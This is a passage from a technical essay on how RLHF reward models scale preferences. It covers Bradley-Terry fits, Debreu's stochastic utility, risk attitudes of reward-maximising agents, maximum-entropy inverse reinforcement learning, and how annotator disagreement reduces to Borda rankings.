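The spacing between three or more options is just as artificial. The traveller from the first section prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility for Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Suppose she always chooses the option she prefers, each pair is compared equally often, and the fit includes a penalty on squared scores. The fitted reward for Bangkok is then exactly halfway between the other two. This would be true for any traveller with the same ranking, because the data are symmetric between the top and bottom of the ranking.

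Davidson and Marschak (1958) ran into the same difficulty in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, when they wanted to estimate how often students would choose one small money wager over another. In a pilot study, students who saw the same pair again almost always repeated their choice, so nearly every estimated probability would have been 0 or 1. The wagers had the same average payoff, so strong preferences were an unlikely explanation. The students' remarks led Davidson and Marschak to suspect that the students were remembering their earlier answers.

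### One label per pair

In the main experiment, Davidson and Marschak never offered a student the same pair twice. RLHF datasets usually have only one label per pair too. We can't calculate a choice frequency from one answer, yet a reward model trained on such data produces reward gaps of many sizes between responses.

The gaps come from pooling different pairs that the network represents similarly. Suppose for simplicity that the score of a response depends on only two features, whether it is correct and whether it is polite. Annotators label 100 pairs that differ only in correctness, once each, and the correct response wins 95 times. They also label 100 pairs that differ only in politeness, and the polite response wins 70 times. The best fit gives correctness a weight of ln(95/5) = 2.94 and politeness a weight of ln(70/30) = 0.85. We can predict from these weights that a correct but rude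 response will beat a polite but incorrect one 89% of the time, although nobody has compared such a pair.

The 70% is a frequency across 100 pairs of texts, probably from many annotators, so it doesn't imply that any individual was inconsistent. The fitted weight also depends on which pairs the network treats as alike. Suppose half of the politeness pairs were replies to complaints, where the polite response won 45 times out of 50, and the other half were technical answers, where it won 25 out of 50. A network that can distinguish the two kinds will give politeness a weight of 2.20 in replies to complaints and zero in technical answers. A network that can't distinguish them will give it a weight of 0.85 everywhere, even with the same labels.

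If a network is flexible enough to tell every pair apart, it can fit each label perfectly, and the gaps between its scores will grow without limit, as they do for a perfectly consistent chooser. Regularisation prevents this. The term covers anything in training that favours small or smooth scores, such as a penalty on large weights or early stopping. It also shrinks the gaps for rare features more than those for common ones. Suppose dangerous medical advice appears in 10 comparisons and spelling errors appear in 1,000, and annotators reject them every time. With the penalty from the table applied to each feature's weight, the gap is 1.6 for dangerous advice and 5.2 for a spelling error.

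Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (*ResponseRank*, 2025) note that standard RLHF has to learn strength of preference entirely by generalising between comparisons, so they add other signals such as response times. Generalisation can space the scores correctly, as it does under the assumptions of Sun and colleagues' convergence proof. But the usual measure of a reward model's quality, the share of new pairs for which it gives the preferred response the higher score, can't show whether the spacing is right, because cubing every score changes the ratios of gaps without changing that share. Comparing predicted probabilities with observed frequencies is a better check, although with one label per pair, the frequencies also have to be calculated by pooling different pairs.

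### Debreu's theorem and the Fechnerian tradition

The case for uniqueness doesn't depend on the logistic curve. Since Gustav Fechner's work in the nineteenth century, psychologists have built scales of sensation from how often people notice a difference between two stimuli. If people notice the difference between one pair of weights as often as the difference between another pair, psychologists using this method treat the two differences in felt heaviness as equal.

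Economists adapted this idea to preference in the 1950s. Write P(a, b) for the probability of choosing a over b. Davidson and Marschak define a utility function u by the condition that

u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) exactly when P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d)

This uses only the order of the probabilities, so it is compatible with any increasing S-shaped curve. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which the curve is logistic.

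In 1958 Gérard Debreu, who later devised the objection about the buses, gave conditions for such a utility to exist in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*. Davidson and Marschak summarise them:

- If one option beats a with probability at least q and another does so with probability at most q, then some option beats a with probability exactly q.
- If P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d).
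- P(a, c) depends continuously on P(a, b) and P(b, c).

The middle condition, called the quadruple condition, is the most substantive. It must hold if utility differences determine the probabilities, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) rearranges to u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d). The other two ensure there are enough options to measure with. If no choice is ever completely certain, the three conditions imply that u exists and is unique up to scale and an added constant.

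If we find an option M such that people choose C over M as often as they choose M over A, the utility of M must be exactly halfway between those of A and C, whatever the shape of the curve. We can then find the quarter points by repeating this between A and M and between M and C, and so on, until we have a scale for measuring every other option.

With few options, the order of the choice probabilities only loosely constrains the utilities. Suppose we have only A, B and C, with B beating A 90% of the time and C beating B 60%. From the order of these probabilities, we can infer only that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. If A is 0 and C is 1, B could be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. The logistic curve puts B at 0.84 and Thurstone's normal curve puts it at 0.83, so the choice between these two curves hardly matters here, but we need to assume some curve to get a number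 at all.

Uniqueness also has a limit that no amount of data removes. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a utility relatively cardinal if it is unique up to scale and an added constant only within a given format. Here the format is that differences determine the probabilities. We can equally well use ratios, as Luce did with his strengths v, where v is exp(βr):

| Option | Fitted reward r (β = 1) | Luce's strength v |
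|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 |
| B | 2.20 | 9 |
| C | 2.60 | 13.5 |

Both columns predict the same choices. The gap between A and B is 5.4 times the gap between B and C in the reward column (r) and 1.8 times in the strength column (v). An agent choosing between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of A will take B if it maximises average r and the lottery if it maximises average v. The comparisons give us no reason to average one column rather than the other.

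Baccelli and Mongin show that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is also cardinal only relative to a format for representing preferences, since the exponential of expected utility ranks lotteries the same way. But the format for von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is expected utility, which the agent maximises.

### Does reliable choice mean strong preference?

There is a good argument that how consistently people choose one option over another reflects how much more they value it. People judge the value of options with some error. If the errors are about the same size for all options, they will often hide a small difference in value but seldom a large one. People also have reason to be more careful when more is at stake. An annotator has little reason to read two long answers closely if a mistake would hardly matter, but will read them again after realising that one of them could lead to someone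 being injured.

Some of Davidson and Marschak's results fit this. They looked for cycles, in which a student chose one wager over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. Cycles were more common when the wagers' average payoffs differed by at most half a cent than when they differed by at least a cent.

But reliability also depends on how easy a difference is to see. Suppose annotators choose a good answer over a copy with a spelling error 99% of the time, and over an answer that gives dangerous medical advice 99.9% of the time. The fitted reward gaps are 4.6 and 6.9, so the dangerous advice comes out one and a half times as bad as the spelling error. For it to come out a thousand times as bad, people would have to choose it less than once in 10^1995 comparisons. Even if annotators always meant to reject the dangerous advice, misclicking once per thousand labels would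 keep the gap at 6.9.

Early researchers knew about this problem. Davidson and Marschak quote an old rule from psychophysics that differences noticed equally often are equal, "unless noticed always or never". In their example, a person always chooses six cents over five and always chooses a large sum over nothing. Their definition of utility would make the two differences in utility equal, which they call "intuitively absurd".

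A defender of the frequency method can reply that we should never measure a large gap with a single comparison. Instead, we can build a series of answers from the dangerous one up to the good one, where each answer beats the one below it 75% of the time. Each step adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the reward gap, so ten steps give a gap of about 11.0. No single comparison has to be almost certain, and the total gap can be as large as needed to represent the preference.

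The ladder works only if the gaps between options add up. Baccelli and Mongin recount a case where they don't, which Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, described in a letter to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, leaning slightly towards the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, leaning slightly towards the bicycle. But he chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation.

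Suppose he chooses the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55% of the time, the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time, and the better bicycle over the ordinary one 99% of the time. Adding the log-odds from the two pony comparisons gives a reward gap between the bicycles of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, but the direct comparison gives 4.6. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best Bradley-Terry fit predicts 70%, 70% and 84%, which is wrong for all three pairs. Luce and his co-author Patrick Suppes discussed the example at length and conceded that they could not fully accommodate it.

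The misspelled copy is like the ordinary bicycle. It is almost identical to the original, so the error stands out and nearly everyone rejects the copy. If we instead compared each version with a different answer of similar quality, people would choose less consistently, and the fitted penalty for the spelling error might be 0.4 instead of 4.6. The penalty depends on which pairs the designer collected. How reliably people choose an option is reasonable evidence of how strongly they prefer it when the comparisons are about equally easy, as with wagers of a few cents, but preference datasets mix easy comparisons with hard ones.

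### The older dispute over von Neumann-Morgenstern utility

Economists had a similar argument about lotteries. Suppose a person prefers a coin flip between w and z to a coin flip between x and y. In terms of expected utility,

½u(w) + ½u(z) > ½u(x) + ½u(y)

which rearranges to

u(w) − u(x) > u(y) − u(z)

Many economists concluded that she prefers w to x more strongly than she prefers y to z. Her choice gives her w instead of x if the coin lands heads, and z instead of y if it lands tails. The two results are equally likely, so it seems that she must have weighed the gain from one exchange against the loss from the other.

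Others thought this was a mistake. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that von Neumann and Morgenstern had measured something different from what earlier economists meant by measurable utility. In 1957 Luce and Howard Raiffa made an objection that Baccelli and Mongin call straightforward but powerful. The axioms are only about how a person ranks lotteries, not how strongly she prefers one to another, so rearranging the inequality can't show that the differences in utility measure strength of preference. Her choice might reflect her attitude to risk, as with Buchak's character Bob, who wants the second $50 as much as the first and still turns down the coin flip.

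Baccelli and Mongin apply the same objection to choice probabilities, because the conditions for a utility such as Debreu's don't mention strength of preference either. They add that probabilistic choice models are meant for people who have no stable ranking of the options, or who make errors in acting on one. They think it would be strange to credit such people with a precise ranking of preference differences.

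They do accept one way of measuring strength of preference from choices, which needs neither lotteries nor frequencies. Suppes and Muriel Winet suggested in 1955 giving someone a toaster and a floor waxer, then asking whether she would rather trade the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her answer directly compares two improvements, and the axioms for this kind of choice are about such comparisons.

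On the view that utility is whatever a person's choices maximise on average, the dispute over whether it measures the strength of her desires hardly matters for an agent that has to gamble on her behalf. An agent with her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility would rank lotteries as she does either way. A reward fitted to choices between certain outcomes is not guaranteed to produce the same ranking.

### The premise about lotteries

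To connect fitted rewards with lotteries, we need another premise. For two lotteries L and M, it is that

P(L over M) = σ(β(E[r | L] − E[r | M]))

where E[r | L] is the average reward of the outcomes of L. Jeon and colleagues build this premise into their version of the Boltzmann model. It combines two assumptions: that each lottery has a score that predicts choices in the same way as the score of a certain outcome, and that this score is the average of the outcomes' scores. People's choices can fit the first without fitting the second.

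Take a coin flip between A and C, whose scores are 0 and 2.60. The average is 1.30. Now suppose that another group of people makes the same choices among A, B and C but treats the flip as if its score were 0.81:

| Choice | Flip scored at the average, 1.30 | Flip scored at 0.81 |
|---|---|---|
| C over the flip | 79% | 86% |
| B over the flip | 71% | 80% |
| The flip over A | 79% | 69% |

Both groups follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, for lotteries as well as sure outcomes. The cautious group may also satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in the choices they make most often. In that case they have a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility, but it is a concave function of the fitted reward, not the fitted reward itself. For this group, for example, an outcome with a fitted reward of 0.81 lies halfway between A and C in utility. If we only ask people to choose among A, B and C,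 we can't tell which group we are dealing with, however many answers we collect.

Davidson and Marschak turned the premise into a testable condition. For any a and b, people should choose a over the coin flip as often as they choose the coin flip over b. The left column of the table meets this condition, with 79% in both cases, and the right column doesn't. They proved that, given the quadruple condition and enough options, this midpoint condition holds exactly when the utility of every even-chance wager is the average of the utilities of its two outcomes. Choices between certain outcomes and choices between coin flips then give the same scale. Debreu treated the two separately, covering coin flips in another work of the same year, *Cardinal Utility for Even-chance Mixtures of Pairs of Sure Prospects*.

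The experiment tested some consequences of the theory on 17 students at Stanford. Each student made 319 choices between wagers that depended on the roll of a die with a nonsense syllable on each face. Some sets of three choices tested whether the students' preferences between wagers formed cycles. Others tested whether the utility gaps implied by their choices formed cycles, for example if gap I was larger than gap J, J larger than K, and K larger than I. There were 76 sets of each kind. A student who answered at random would have produced 19 cycles of each kind on average. The students averaged 10.4 cycles in preferences and 10.7 in utility gaps. Davidson and Marschak had calculated that about 10.45 would be expected if the theory were true, under a rough assumption about how the choice probabilities were distributed.

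This is weak support for the premise. Davidson and Marschak worried that a taste or distaste for gambling would distort the results, so they never had students choose between a sure outcome and a wager that might produce it. They also chose sums of money that they expected to be evenly spaced in utility. They note that a student who always took the wager with the smaller spread would have produced no cycles. If the sums were evenly spaced in utility, someone who follows Buchak's formula with w(p) = p² would always take that wager, and so would pass the test while violating the premise. No student was that consistent, but a preference for smaller spreads seems to be part of the reason one student had the fewest cycles.

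## How does a wrong reward scale change the risks an agent takes?

Suppose the fitted reward r ranks guaranteed outcomes as a person does, but spaces them differently from her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility u. Then r = g(u) for some increasing function g. An agent that maximises average reward acts like a person whose utility is g(u), so the shape of g determines how its attitude to risk differs from hers.

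If the outcomes are amounts of something, such as money, we can calculate the difference with the Arrow-Pratt coefficient:

1. The slope of the reward curve is r′ = g′(u) × u′.
2. The slope changes at the rate r″ = g″(u) × (u′)² + g′(u) × u″.
3. Dividing the second by the first and changing the sign gives the agent's coefficient:

−r″/r′ = −u″/u′ − [g″(u)/g′(u)] × u′

The first term is the person's own risk aversion, and the rest is the error. If g is concave (it flattens as u rises), g″ is negative and the agent is more risk-averse than she is. If g is convex (it steepens as u rises), the agent is less risk-averse than she is and may even seek risk. In both cases the agent ranks guaranteed outcomes in the same order as she does, because g is increasing.

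For example, take a person whose utility for x pounds is √x, and a coin flip that pays £64 or £144. Her certainty equivalent is £100. Four agents with differently spaced rewards would value the flip as follows:

| Fitted reward | g(u) | Coefficient at £100 | Certainty equivalent of the flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ ln x | ln u (concave) | 0.010 | £96 |
| √x | u | 0.005 | £100 |
| x | u² (convex) | 0 | £104 |
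| x² | u⁴ (more convex) | −0.010 | £111 |

Designers sometimes apply a concave g on purpose. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) uses one to give more weight to very low rewards and less to rewards above a satisfactory level. Under the formula, this makes an agent more cautious. Whether it brings the agent closer to what people want depends on how the original rewards were spaced, and comparisons between outcomes that are certain don't determine that spacing.

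### From choice rates to gambles

Annotators mostly compare texts, which don't come in amounts, so we can't calculate the slope of reward with respect to an amount. We can instead look for a gamble that the agent finds exactly as good as a guaranteed outcome. The examples below use invented choice rates to illustrate the arithmetic.

Take the earlier example, in which people choose B over A 90% of the time and C over B 60% of the time. The agent is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble on C or A when the chance of C is

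p = ln(odds of B over A) / [ln(odds of B over A) + ln(odds of C over B)]

This is 2.20/2.60, or 84%, whatever β is. Now suppose the person finds B exactly as good as an even chance of A or C. Her utilities for A, B and C are then 0, 0.5 and 1, so g is concave. She would gladly give up B for an 80% chance of C and a 20% chance of A, but an agent acting for her would refuse.

If we swap the two percentages, so that B beats A 60% of the time and C beats B 90% of the time, the agent needs only a 16% chance of C to give up B for a gamble between C and A. It would accept a gamble with a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A, even though the gamble's expected utility for her is 0.2 and B's is 0.5. Her ranking and her attitude to gambles are the same in both cases, and only the consistency of her answers has changed.

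In the first case, the agent and the person disagree only when the chance of C is between 50% and 84%, and in the second only when it is between 16% and 50%. A wrong scale does no harm when the result of every action is certain.

A more general result suggests that the Boltzmann model can be wrong without doing much damage. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares it with the assumption that people always act optimally. If people depart from optimality in any way, a reward inferred under that assumption can lead to the wrong policy. A reward inferred under the Boltzmann model still has the right optimal policies when people depart from the model in many different ways.

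That guarantee applies to the environment where people gave the demonstrations. If the probabilities change, the agent may face gambles on which its threshold leads to a different choice from the person's. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced those errors.

### A catastrophe example

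The errors are most worrying when one of the outcomes is much worse than the others. Suppose annotators compare three results of a task:

- An adequate result beats a catastrophic one 99% of the time. Annotators always mean to reject the catastrophe, and slips make up the other 1%.
- An excellent result beats an adequate one 90% of the time.

The fitted gaps are ln 99 = 4.60 and ln 9 = 2.20. If q is the chance of catastrophe, the agent gives up a sure adequate result for a gamble on the excellent one as long as

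(1 − q) × 2.20 > q × 4.60

This holds up to q = 32%. If a person would accept only a 0.1% chance, the agent's limit is more than 300 times hers. If offered ten independent gambles, each with a 30% chance of catastrophe, the agent would take them all and have about a 3% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

More careful labelling helps little. If annotators mistakenly choose the catastrophe once in 1,000 comparisons, the limit falls to 24%, and if they do so once in a million, it is still 14%. Lowering it to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 10^94.

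A designer could instead include slips in the choice model, for example by assuming that 2% of labels are random clicks. The catastrophe would then win 1% of comparisons even if the true reward gap were infinite. The designer would no longer mistake a 99% preference rate for evidence of a moderate gap, but an infinite gap would now fit the data best, so the designer would still need another source for the size of the gap.

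### Can a chain of comparisons widen the gap?

The ladder from the previous section, in which each result beats the one below it 75% of the time, might avoid the problem. Slips matter much less on a ladder, because a few random clicks hardly change a rate of 75%. The agent accepts less risk as the number of steps grows:

| Steps from catastrophic to adequate | Fitted gap | Highest chance of catastrophe the agent accepts |
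|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11.0 | 17% |
| 50 | 54.9 | 3.8% |
| 198 | 217.5 | 1.0% |

So a long enough chain can lower the agent's limit as far as necessary. If the noise in people's judgements is equally large at every point on the utility scale, the total gap is also correct. Designers then can't inflate the gap by adding more steps, because steps that are closer together have choice rates closer to 50%. But a designer would have to find or write hundreds of intermediate results, which ordinary preference data are unlikely to contain.

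A bigger problem is that the noise may grow with the size of the outcomes. For many physical quantities, such as weight, the smallest difference people notice is roughly proportional to the amount. Suppose annotators judge accidents this way, and choose the smaller of two accidents 75% of the time whenever the larger one injures 1.5 times as many people. They would then choose two injuries over three as often as they choose 200,000 over 300,000.

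The fitted reward for n injuries is then −2.71 × ln n. It falls by the same amount from one injury to 1,000 as from 1,000 to a million, because each range covers about 17 steps of the ladder. The agent is therefore indifferent between 1,000 certain injuries and a coin flip between one injury and a million. Anyone who wants to minimize the average number of injuries would reject the flip, which averages about 500,000.

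In this case u is −n and g is convex, so the agent seeks risk where the person is neutral. This mismatch doesn't show up in the data, because the odds multiply correctly across every chain of comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model fits perfectly. Adding steps doesn't help either, since the total stays the same.

### Differences that are easy or hard to see

Noise can also vary from pair to pair because some differences are harder to see. In the A, B and C example, if β was twice as high when comparing A with B as when comparing B with C, the agent should demand a 73% chance of C instead of 84%.

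The mistake is more dangerous when the important comparison is hard to judge. Suppose annotators compare two programs, one of which has a subtle security hole, and choose the safe one only 60% of the time. They choose an excellent program over the safe one 90% of the time, because its better design is obvious. An agent trained on these answers, which have the swapped percentages from earlier, would accept up to an 84% chance of a security hole to get the better design, even if every annotator would have been horrified to learn about the hole.

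*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary between comparisons according to how reliable each answer is likely to be. If the designer knows that β was much lower for the security comparison, she can correct the gap. But she needs evidence other than the choices to tell how hard each comparison was.

Unequal noise can even put the options in the wrong order. Suppose annotators compare three answers, X, Y and Z, equally often:

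- X beats Y 55% of the time.
- X beats Z 60% of the time.
- Y beats Z 80% of the time, perhaps because Y and Z have the same layout and the difference between them is easy to spot.

X wins both of its comparisons, but the best fit scores Z at 0, X at 0.78 and Y at 0.92, so Y ranks first. If the designer leaves out the comparisons between Y and Z, X ranks first instead.

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that the learned reward r can order outcomes differently from people's utility u when annotators' attention affects their reliability. For choice rates close to 50%, the fit matches score differences to people's log-odds as closely as possible, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. The paper calls the result a "graph-dependent compression" of people's values, because it depends on which pairs the designer chose to compare. When the order changes, r is no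 longer an increasing function of u, and the agent can make the wrong choice even when nothing is uncertain.

### Rescaling the whole reward

All these errors come from the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the choices of an agent that maximises expected reward, because every option's expected reward is multiplied by that number too. The agent in the A, B and C example still requires an 84% chance of C.

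The overall scale does matter for a policy trained with a KL penalty, because at the optimum the starting model's probability for each response y is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(r(y)/η). Doubling the rewards squares the factor by which training changes the odds between two responses. Suppose a starting model is equally likely to give a catastrophic, an adequate or an excellent response, with the fitted gaps from before and η = 1:

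| Rewards multiplied by | Catastrophic | Adequate | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 24% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 10% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.00012% | 1.2% | 98.8% |

Halving the rewards makes the catastrophic response 24 times as likely. An expected-reward maximiser would give the excellent response in all three cases.

If a designer hires less careful annotators and leaves η unchanged, the gaps between fitted rewards all shrink and the policy stays closer to its starting model. She can offset this by reducing η, but changing η can't fix errors in the relative spacing of the outcomes' rewards.

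The starting model also affects which gambles the policy takes. Suppose one response leads to B for certain, and another, the gamble, leads to C 80% of the time and A 20% of the time. The gamble's expected reward is 0.12 lower. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response, the trained policy gives the gamble 47% of the time with η = 1 and 24% with η = 0.1. If the starting model favours the gamble by 9 to 1, these figures rise to 89% and 74%. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) explains that we can treat such a prior tendency as part of the reward. With η = 1, favouring the gamble by 9 to 1 is equivalent to adding 2.20 to its reward, far more than the 0.12 difference in expected reward.

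### Weighting whole trajectories

In a policy with a KL penalty, the exponential weights apply to responses, which the policy controls. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, in its original form, applies them to whole trajectories. If actions have random results, a trajectory includes events that nobody chose, and the model becomes

P(ξ) ∝ (probability of the chance events in ξ) × exp(r(ξ))

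*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows what goes wrong with an example simplified from a thesis by Ziebart (2010), *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*. An agent can take a long, safe path to a goal, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and a hazard the other half. The goal has a reward of 1 and the hazard −100. Ignoring discounting, the weights are:

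1. The safe path has weight e¹ = 2.72.
2. The shortcut followed by the goal has weight ½ × e¹ = 1.36.
3. The shortcut followed by the hazard has weight ½ × e⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

The model therefore predicts that the agent takes the shortcut a third of the time, although the shortcut's average reward is −49.5. Making the hazard worse barely lowers this probability, because the trajectory that hits the hazard already has almost no weight and the weight of the trajectory that avoids it stays the same.

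Levine explains the mistake as an assumption that the agent can partly control chance. Under this assumption, the agent can make a lucky event happen by accepting a penalty of ln(1/p) in reward, where p is the event's true probability. The penalty is 0.69 for a coin flip and 6.9 for a one-in-1,000 chance. An agent that plans this way would prefer a one-in-1,000 chance of a reward of 10, with nothing otherwise, to a certain reward of 3, because 10 minus the penalty is 3.1.

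We can also describe the mistake with a convex g. Rawat writes the value of action a in state s as

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + τ log E[exp(V(s′)/τ)]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state and τ is a temperature. This replaces the average of V with the certainty equivalent of an exponential utility, which has an Arrow-Pratt coefficient of −1/τ. With τ = 1, an even chance of 1 or −100 is worth 0.31, and with τ = 100 it is worth −37. It approaches the true average of −49.5 only as τ becomes very large. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 is equivalent to dividing τ by 100, so in this model the overall scale changes the agent's attitude to risk itself.

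Rawat calls this optimism an artefact of the inference, but some designers choose such a formula deliberately. *CurveRL* (2026) describes a family of training objectives for language models that includes exponential utility, where a higher setting puts exponentially more weight on high-reward responses. It argues that no setting is best in general, because the choice reflects the designer's attitude to risk.

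### The causal-entropy correction

According to *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the original method had a rigorous derivation for deterministic environments but only a heuristic argument for random ones. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, identify the problem as one of timing. An agent learns the result of a random event only after acting, so the result can't influence the action. They maximise the entropy of each action given only what the agent knows when it acts. Without discounting, this leads to two equations:

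Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a)

The first averages over chance in the ordinary way, and the second applies the exponential only to the agent's choice of action. We can compare the two methods by changing the reward for the hazard:

| Reward for the hazard | Shortcut taken, trajectory weighting | Shortcut taken, causal entropy |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 36% | 27% |
| −10 | 33% | 0.4% |
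| −100 | 33% | about 1 in 10^22 |

The difference also affects what a designer can infer from demonstrations. Suppose a person takes the safe path 99% of the time. The causal version can fit this with a reward of −8.2 for the hazard, but the trajectory-weighted version predicts that she takes the safe path at most two thirds of the time, whatever the reward for the hazard.

*An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that maximising the entropy of whole trajectories gives agents a bonus for entering unpredictable parts of the environment, which maximising causal entropy avoids. Suppose two actions have the same reward, but one leads to a single place and the other to any of ten places with equal probability. An agent that maximises trajectory entropy takes the second action 91% of the time, while an agent that maximises causal entropy takes each half the time.

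Levine derives the same correction in a different way. He requires the probabilities of chance events in the model to match the true ones, then looks for the best policy under that restriction. The resulting agent is risk-neutral in the fitted reward.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on a simulated helicopter with random disturbances, using five imperfect demonstrations of hovering. Controllers built from the learned costs did at least as well on average as the demonstrations, and often better. But they compared their method with maximum margin planning, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the way their method handles chance.

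The causal method requires the probabilities of chance events, which are often impractical to obtain in large environments. The 2022 primer describes two methods that avoid this requirement, guided cost learning and adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. Both rely on the assumption that the environment is deterministic, so their results may not hold where chance affects outcomes.

A language model that writes a single answer meets this assumption, because adding a word to a text has only one possible result. An assistant that holds a conversation or uses tools doesn't meet it, because it can't fully predict users' replies or the tools' output. If a designer weighted whole conversations by the exponential of their reward, the assistant could learn to repeat reckless actions that happened to work.

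### Tests of risk alignment

Schweizer and Geyer-Schulz (2023), in *Evaluating the Risk Alignment of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call an agent risk-aligned if it acts according to its user's attitude to risk. They designed experiments in gridworlds (simple simulated environments made of squares) and ran them on the agent that Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced in 2017, an early form of RLHF. Their one-page abstract reports no numerical results, so we can't tell how badly the agent did. But it is concerned that the comparisons may contain no information about risk and that the learning algorithm doesn't explicitly model risk.

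The shortcut example illustrates the first reason. Christiano's agent learns from people who compare pairs of short clips of its behaviour. One clip might show it reaching the goal by the shortcut, and another might show it hitting the hazard. A cautious person and a bold person would both prefer the first clip, and if they like arriving early, both would also prefer it to a clip of the safe path. Neither has said whether the shortcut was worth the risk, because each clip shows only one of the possible outcomes. The agent has to combine the fitted rewards with the probabilities itself, and it does so by averaging.

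This way of combining them is standard. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024) observe in *RA-PbRL* that most work on RLHF and related methods optimises average reward, and Skalse and Abate note that most inverse reinforcement learning assumes people are risk-neutral.

Showing people the probabilities as well would give the agent some information about risk. But *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) warns that a learner that assumes people choose by expected reward can still confuse how much they value an outcome with how they weigh uncertainty. If someone refuses the shortcut because she dislikes gambling, the learner may overestimate how bad she finds the hazard.

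## What happens when inconsistent answers come from disagreement or missing information?

A dataset can contain inconsistent answers even if no annotator ever hesitates, because people want different things. Suppose 100 people compare responses X and Y. For 51 of them, X is better than Y by 1 unit of utility, and for the other 49 it is worse by 10. If everyone votes without error, X wins 51% of the comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model scores it ln(51/49) = 0.04 higher than Y. But on average, people are 4.39 units worse off with X:

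0.51 × 1 − 0.49 × 10 = −4.39

Fitting one Boltzmann model to all the answers treats them as if they came from one person. Someone who picked X 51% of the time would be close to indifferent, so the fitted reward for X is only 0.04 higher than for the alternative, although nobody in this group is indifferent. The gap would still be 0.04 if X left each of the 49 people who rejected it 1,000 units worse off.

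Some indecision would improve the result. If everyone followed the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, the 51 people would pick X only 73% of the time, and the other 49 would almost never pick it. X would win 37% of the comparisons, and the learned reward for Y would be 0.52 higher. Y would come first only because the people with less at stake make more mistakes.

If an assistant can't distinguish the two kinds of user, giving X is a gamble with a 51% chance of a gain of 1 and a 49% chance of a loss of 10. How a designer combines annotators' answers therefore affects the risks the assistant takes with each user.

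### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's answer but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the date, the instructions she was following, and any random error or systematic bias in her judgement. They write a person's utility as u(a, z), where a is the option and z is the hidden context. The fitted reward can depend only on a.

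In their example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college, and asks its users whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but a poorer student may never find out how to pay for college.

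### The Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to such data ranks options by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the options, counting a comparison with itself as half a win.

The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and each option has its own score. Here p(a, c) is the share of comparisons between a and c that a wins, and n is the number of options.

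1. At the best fit, the updates for each option balance, so its predicted wins equal its actual wins: Σ σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ p(a, c), where both sums run over all options c.
2. The right-hand side is n times the Borda count of a.
3. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(a), and it is the same function for every option. The option with the higher Borda count must therefore have the higher score.

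The result also holds with a penalty on squared scores. The penalty adds a multiple of r(a) to the left-hand side, which still increases with r(a).

The following example from their paper has three responses, here called E, F and G. The last column, which is not from the paper, shows the scores the Bradley-Terry model would give them.

| Response | Utility | Average utility | Borda count | Fitted reward |
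|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 10 for 60% of people, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.57 | 1.03 |
| F | 3 for 90% of people, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| G | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 | 0 |

E has by far the highest average utility, and 60% of people prefer it to each of the others. But F comes first because it beats G 90% of the time. If the designer never compared F with G, E would come first. As in the previous section, the fit weights each pair by how often it appears in the data. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves this for any choice rates. Giving every pair equal weight produces the Borda ranking.

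An option's Borda count is also its average percentile. We find the share of options that each person ranks below it, counting ties as half, and average over people. Someone who finds an option slightly worse than all the others and someone who finds it catastrophic both rank it last, so they affect its Borda count equally.

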